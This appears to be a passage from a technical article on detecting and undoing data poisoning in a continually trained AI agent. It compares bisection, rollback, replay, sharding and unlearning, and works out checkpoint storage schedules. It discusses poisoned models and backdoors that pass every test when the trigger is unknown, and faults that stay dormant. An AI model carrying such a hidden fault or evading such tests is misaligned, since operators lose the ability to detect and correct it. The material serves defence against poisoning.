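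Each test has to be reliable. If a faulty version shows the fault in only 30% of attempts, one attempt will probably miss it, and the operator needs 13 attempts to bring the chance of a miss below 1%. If version 50 wrongly passes, the search moves on to versions 51 to 100, all of which are faulty, and identifies 51 as the first faulty version. The operator then restores version 50 with the fault still in it. If a clean version wrongly fails, the operator only goes back further than necessary.

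#### Dormant faults

Bisection finds the first version that shows a fault, which may come long after the bad data. In the two-weight model from the section on repeated unlearning, a bad answer has strength $g \times k$, where $k$ stores the false fact and all answers of the same form share $g$. Suppose the agent learns the false fact in update 20, which sets $k$ to 4, but $g$ stays at 0 until update 60, when the agent learns that form of answer from good data. Versions 20 to 59 pass every test, so bisection identifies update 60.

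The operator would then restore version 59 and remove the data from update 60, even though that data was sound. The fault would disappear, so the repair would seem to have worked. But the fault would return when the agent next learned to give answers of that form, because $k$ would still be 4.

Finding out when a backdoor first appeared is even harder, because every version will pass the tests of an operator who doesn't know the trigger. Tests of a model's internal activations, like those of Vo and colleagues, might reveal some dormant faults, but only if the operator knows what to look for.

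#### Gradual and intermittent faults

If a fault grows slowly, the version the operator restores depends on the error rate they choose as the threshold for a fault. Suppose the agent makes a certain mistake in 1% of tasks up to version 20, and bad data then raises the rate by 0.4 percentage points with every update. An operator who sets the threshold at 10% will identify version 43 as the first faulty one and restore version 42, which contains 22 contaminated updates. A lower threshold would identify an earlier version but require much more testing. The operator would need roughly 12,000 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling version 21 (1.4%) from version 20 (1%).

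Later training can also suppress a fault for a while. For example, versions 20 to 40 might be faulty and versions 41 to 70 look clean before the fault returns. A bisection that first tests version 50 would find no fault there, search only later versions and end at version 71 instead of version 20. Testing every tenth version before starting the bisection would reveal this pattern with about ten extra tests. It would also show whether the fault had grown gradually, but it wouldn't reveal a dormant fault.

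The operator can check the date from bisection against the records. If bisection points to update 60 but the suspicious website first appears in the data from update 20, the operator should restore version 19.

### What an unknown start date means for rollback and shards

A plain rollback to a checkpoint that predates all the bad data removes the effects of even the records nobody has found, because it discards all later training. Replaying the later data loses this advantage, since it puts the undiscovered records back into training. An operator with an incomplete list of bad records could compromise by replaying only data from sources unconnected to the fault.

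When it is uncertain when the poisoning began, an older checkpoint is the safe choice, but each step further back discards more good updates. If the fault may have been dormant from the beginning, only the original model is certain to be free of it.

With sharded training, the operator needs to know which shards contain bad data, and a short list of bad records won't reliably show this if the records were divided at random. On average, the 8 bad records found in the audit would fall in 5.7 of 10 shards, leaving about four that look clean. But all 80 bad records would almost certainly be spread across every shard. Models retrained on the shards known to be affected would also still learn from the undiscovered bad records in them.

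If the fault came from one source, dividing the data by source avoids this problem, and the operator doesn't need a start date either. With monthly shards, the operator still has to guess when the fault began, but removing an extra month loses only that month's data, whereas rolling back another month also adds to the updates that the agent has to relearn. However, sharding weakens performance from the start. In their MUBox tests, Li and colleagues found that dividing CIFAR-10 into just five shards lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 83.8% before they removed anything.

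## The remedies compared on one agent

Suppose an agent with 7 billion weights has gone through 100 updates, one every five hours, the same interval as for Cursor's coding agent. The operator discovers a fault after the last update, almost 21 days in. Each update trained all the weights on 1,000 new trajectories and used each trajectory once. Version 0 is the clean original model, and version 70 is the agent after update 70. The operator has saved a full checkpoint of every version.

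The remedies perform very differently depending on where the bad records are, so we compare three cases:

- Single update: 20 bad records all entered training in update 71, and the operator has found them all.
- Scattered: five random updates each contained one bad record, and the operator has found all five.
- Unknown start: bad records began to arrive somewhere between updates 40 and 71 and kept coming until the end. The operator has found only some of them.

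The figures in this section are illustrations calculated from these assumptions, not measurements of a real agent.

| | Single update | Scattered | Unknown start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates lost by plain rollback | 30 | 84 on average | 61 |
| Share of training to replay | 30% | 84% on average | 61% |
| Later batches that a contaminated agent produced | 29 | 83 on average | up to 60 |
| Shards to retrain out of 10, records divided at random | 8.8 on average | 4.1 on average | 10 |
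| Shards to retrain out of 10, ten updates per shard | 1 | 4.2 on average | 7 |
| What approximate unlearning needs | the 20 records and similar good ones | the 5 records and similar good ones | a method that works from a partial list |

In the single-update case, the operator restores version 70 and loses updates 71 to 100, although 980 of the 1,000 trajectories in update 71 were sound. In the scattered case, the first of the five bad records comes in update 101/6 ≈ 17 on average, so the operator loses close to the five sixths of updates that the $m/(m+1)$ rule predicts. The spread around that average is wide, with a 42% chance that the first bad record came in the first ten updates.

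When the start of the fault is unknown, only version 39 and earlier are certain to be clean. If the fault began at update 71, restoring version 39 discards 31 good updates. There are 32 possible first faulty versions, so five tests by bisection could find the right one if the fault shows up reliably.

How much data replay preserves depends on the later batches. If the operator decides the 29 batches after update 71 are too contaminated to use, replay keeps only the 980 good trajectories from that update and is hardly better than rollback.

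How the operator divides the data into shards matters as much as whether the data is sharded at all. Removing the single bad update means repeating 10% of the training with shards by date, 30% with replay and 88% with random shards. For the scattered records, both kinds of sharding require about half as much retraining as replay. When the operator doesn't know when the bad data began, neither kind requires less retraining than replay, because every update from 40 onwards may contain bad records.

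Approximate unlearning needs by far the least compute. Ten passes over the 20 bad records and 20 good ones would process 400 trajectories, or 0.4% of what the agent trained on. In the scattered case, which has five bad records, the figure would be 0.1%. But five bad records among 100,000 may have done no noticeable harm. Before repairing anything, the operator can check this by repeating one affected update without its bad record and comparing the result with the saved version. This check would miss any effect that grew later.

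### How much storage the checkpoints need

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per weight in a full checkpoint, or 98 GB for 7 billion weights. Two of those bytes hold the 16-bit weight the model uses, and the other 12 hold a more precise 32-bit copy and Adam's two running averages. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured 112.47 GB for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, also about 14 bytes per weight. The first version of *Unlearning at Scale*, by Abdullah X, counts only 10 bytes per weight because it leaves out the 32-bit copy.

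| What the operator saves | One version | 100 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 98 GB | 9.8 TB |
| Weights only | 14 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Adapter with its optimizer state | 0.56 GB | 56 GB |
| Adapter weights only | 0.08 GB | 8 GB |

The adapter rows assume 40 million weights at the same number of bytes per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives this figure for a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-weight model, and *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) lists exactly 41,943,040 for one such adapter. Some adapters are smaller, such as the one in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), which has 8.4 million weights and takes up 33.6 MB, compared with 16 GB for the base model.

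An operator who trains an adapter can therefore keep all 100 full adapter checkpoints in less space than one full checkpoint of the whole model. At 2 bits per weight, the adapter's 40 million weights can still memorize about 10 MB of data, so its small size doesn't protect the agent from bad records.

Replay also needs the trajectories. If they average 100,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, the 100,000 trajectories take up 40 GB, which is much less than the full checkpoints but comparable to the adapters.

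A checkpoint that contains only the weights is enough for a rollback, because the restored agent can go straight back into service, but it is a poor starting point for replay. Sun and colleagues warn that resuming training without Adam's averages can cause large spikes or noisy updates.

Storing only what changed between versions saves the most space with weights-only copies. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of a model's 16-bit weights changed between synchronizations during reinforcement learning, because rounding erased most of the changes. A full checkpoint shrinks much less because it includes the 32-bit copy, in which many more weights change. A five-hour update may also change more weights than the paper's shorter interval did. To rebuild an old version, the operator must start from a complete copy and apply every difference file up to that version, so one damaged file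 can spoil all later versions.

Space can also be saved by storing only half of a model's layers at a time. Sun and colleagues did this, later combined two such saves into one checkpoint, and resumed training from it with no loss of quality. This works well after a crash, but a repair also requires both halves to be older than the first bad record. In our example, if one half dates from after update 71, half the layers in the combined checkpoint are contaminated.

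### Saving less often

Saving a full checkpoint only after every $k$th update divides the storage by $k$. The latest clean version is then often missing, so replay has to start from an older one. This adds 0 to $k-1$ updates to the replay, or $(k-1)/2$ on average if each number is equally likely.

| Save every | Storage | Extra replay, average | Extra replay, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| update | 9.8 TB | 0 | 0 |
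| 5 updates | 2.0 TB | 2 | 4 |
| 10 updates | 0.98 TB | 4.5 | 9 |
| 20 updates | 0.49 TB | 9.5 | 19 |

Saving the model after every tenth update instead of every update frees 8.8 TB and adds 4.5 updates of replay on average. Saving after every twentieth frees only another 0.5 TB and adds 5 more updates, so every tenth seems a reasonable choice for this agent. The operator would still have version 70, which the single-update case needs. If the start of the bad data is unknown, the operator would have to begin at version 30 instead of 39 and replay 70 updates instead of 61.

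In a plain rollback, the operator loses those extra updates instead of repeating them. A mixed scheme avoids this loss by keeping ten full checkpoints and only the weights of the other 90 versions, which takes 2.24 TB in total. Any version can then return to service at once, and no replay has to start more than nine updates earlier than necessary.

### Checkpoints at doubling ages

As an agent's history grows, keeping even one checkpoint in ten eventually takes a lot of space. The operator can keep many recent checkpoints and fewer old ones, so that their ages roughly double (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 updates and so on). Backup tools have long offered such schedules. Spinellis (2003) wrote a program that thins out daily backups to match a chosen spread of ages, and archive-rotator's *Algorithms & Examples* describes keeping six files, which the tool replaces every 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 runs respectively.

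The ages can't double exactly, because every checkpoint grows older and the operator can't create one for a past date. One workable rule is to keep the three newest versions, the three newest whose numbers are multiples of 2, the three newest multiples of 4, and so on through the powers of two. After update 100, the operator would have versions 32, 64, 80, 88, 92, 96, 98, 99 and 100, besides the original model. These nine full checkpoints take up 882 GB. After 1,000 updates, there would be only 15.

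With this rule, a replay is always less than twice as long as with a complete set of checkpoints. For example, if the latest clean version is between 32 and 63 updates old, the three newest multiples of 32 reach back at least 64 updates, so one of them is at most 31 updates older than the clean version. The single-update case starts from version 64 and replays 36 updates instead of 30. The unknown-start case starts from version 32 and replays 68 instead of 61. The scattered case gains little, because there is an 86% chance that the first bad record came in the first 32 updates and the operator has to go back to the original model.

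Keeping checkpoints at doubling ages suits faults that the operator finds quickly. *Optimal Backup Strategies Against Cyber Attacks* (Bar-On, Dinur and colleagues, 2017) studies the opposite case, in which malware corrupts every backup for weeks or months before anyone notices. The paper separates the work done since the infection, which no backup could have saved, from the extra work lost between the last clean copy and the infection. To limit the worst extra loss, the copies should be spaced as evenly as possible over the whole history. In our example, nine evenly spaced checkpoints add at most 9 updates of replay, while the nine at doubling ages can add 31.

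Even spacing is hard to maintain because each new checkpoint has to replace an old one. The simplest method is to delete every second checkpoint whenever storage is full, then save half as often. This keeps the longest gap to at most about twice the ideal. *Online Checkpointing with Improved Worst-Case Guarantees* (Bringmann, Doerr and colleagues, 2013) gives schedules that reduce this factor to about 1.4 when the number of checkpoints is a large power of two. Bar-On and colleagues proved that no schedule can do better when there are many checkpoints.

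For an agent that learns for a year, nine evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 175 updates apart, or more than five weeks. Rolling back to remove a fault from yesterday could then erase a month of learning. A schedule of checkpoints whose ages double is therefore the better basic choice for a long-lived agent. The operator can add a few permanent checkpoints, such as versions that have passed a thorough audit, in case a fault stays hidden for months.

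### Dates, lists and guarantees

In all three cases, no remedy recovers what a clean agent would have learned from its own work in the meantime, because no clean agent did that work. The remedies differ mainly in what the operator must know and must have saved.

| Remedy | Needed beforehand | Guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Weights from before the fault | No record from after that date shaped the weights | Discards good learning, or restores a faulty version if the date is wrong |
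| Replay | A clean full checkpoint, the later trajectories and, for bit-exact replay, a training log | The listed records did not enter training | Trains again on bad records missing from the list and on data from the contaminated agent |
| Sharded training | Separate parts from the start | The listed records did not train any part in use | Bad records reach most of the shards, and the agent may be weaker from the start |
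| Subtraction with an old checkpoint | Old weights and the bad records | None | Removes too little, or removes good knowledge as well |
| Approximate unlearning from current weights | The bad records and usually some good ones | None | Damages other skills, or lets the fault return in later training |

Rollback needs a date before the bad data arrived, approximate unlearning needs examples of the bad records, and replay needs both the date and a list of the bad records. In the unknown-start case, the list is incomplete but version 39 is certainly clean, which favors plain rollback.

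### Combining the remedies

These remedies take different amounts of time, so an operator can use one to limit the harm while preparing another. Abdullah X's first version describes a program that chooses among them for privacy requests:

1. If the unwanted data trained only one adapter, the program deletes that adapter.
2. If the data entered within the last few training steps, it undoes those steps from stored differences.
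3. If the request is urgent, it applies an approximate correction, trains briefly on good data and tests the result. A failed test leads to replay.
4. Otherwise it replays the training from a clean checkpoint.

The approximate correction is used only until the replay finishes. Abdullah X tested parts of this system on a tiny language model but did not test the whole sequence on a large one.

A faulty agent can do harm with every task, and its work also becomes training data. Its operator should therefore first stop further updates and the automatic deletion of old checkpoints. Under the rule for doubling ages, version 32 would be deleted after 28 more updates, in less than six days. In the unknown-start case, it is the only clean version left besides the original model.

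The next step is to put a clean version into service, which takes only the saved weights. This is version 70 for the single bad update and version 39 for the unknown start. An operator with shards can instead switch off the affected ones. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that halting a live system to retrain even one part can interrupt service, so the remaining shards should keep running during retraining. With an unknown start, however, sharding by date would leave only three of the ten shards in use.

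Replay can then run in the background. Suppose that training takes one of the five hours in each update, and collecting data and testing take the rest. Replaying 30 updates takes 30 hours, during which the restored agent collects six new batches. If the operator also trains on those, and on the batches that arrive during that extra training, the replay catches up after $30/(1-1/5) = 37.5$ hours. The same calculation gives about 76 hours for the unknown start and 105 for the scattered records. If training took all five hours, the replay would never catch up without more processors.

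Without replay, the restored agent could resume learning from version 70. It would need 150 hours to complete 30 new updates, about four times as long as the replay, but all its data would come from clean versions. This approach suits a busy agent better than one with few tasks.

The scattered case is the hardest for this plan, because the clean version may have had only two or three days of training and be much less capable. If the fault is mild, the operator could keep version 100 in service with tighter limits on what it may do, correct it by approximate unlearning, and replace it when the replay is ready. If the fault is dangerous, the clean version is still preferable, even though it is less capable.

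Approximate unlearning can also be useful when earlier versions are missing. Suppose the operator kept only the last ten versions. In the single-update case, versions 91 to 100 are all contaminated, so the only clean weights are the original model's, and returning to them loses all 100 updates. A sensible first attempt would then be to use the original weights to subtract the bad records' effect. In the RESTOR tests, this method recovered much more lost knowledge than methods that used only the current model.

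Any such correction needs tests that distinguish a good repair from a bad one. In Abdullah X's small trial, a model had to score near 0.5 on a privacy test, but a model fully retrained without the unwanted records scored 0.411 and would have been rejected. An agent's operator can first try the tests on saved versions. A useful test passes a version from before the fault and fails version 100. The operator should repeat that test after each of the next updates, in case the fault returns.
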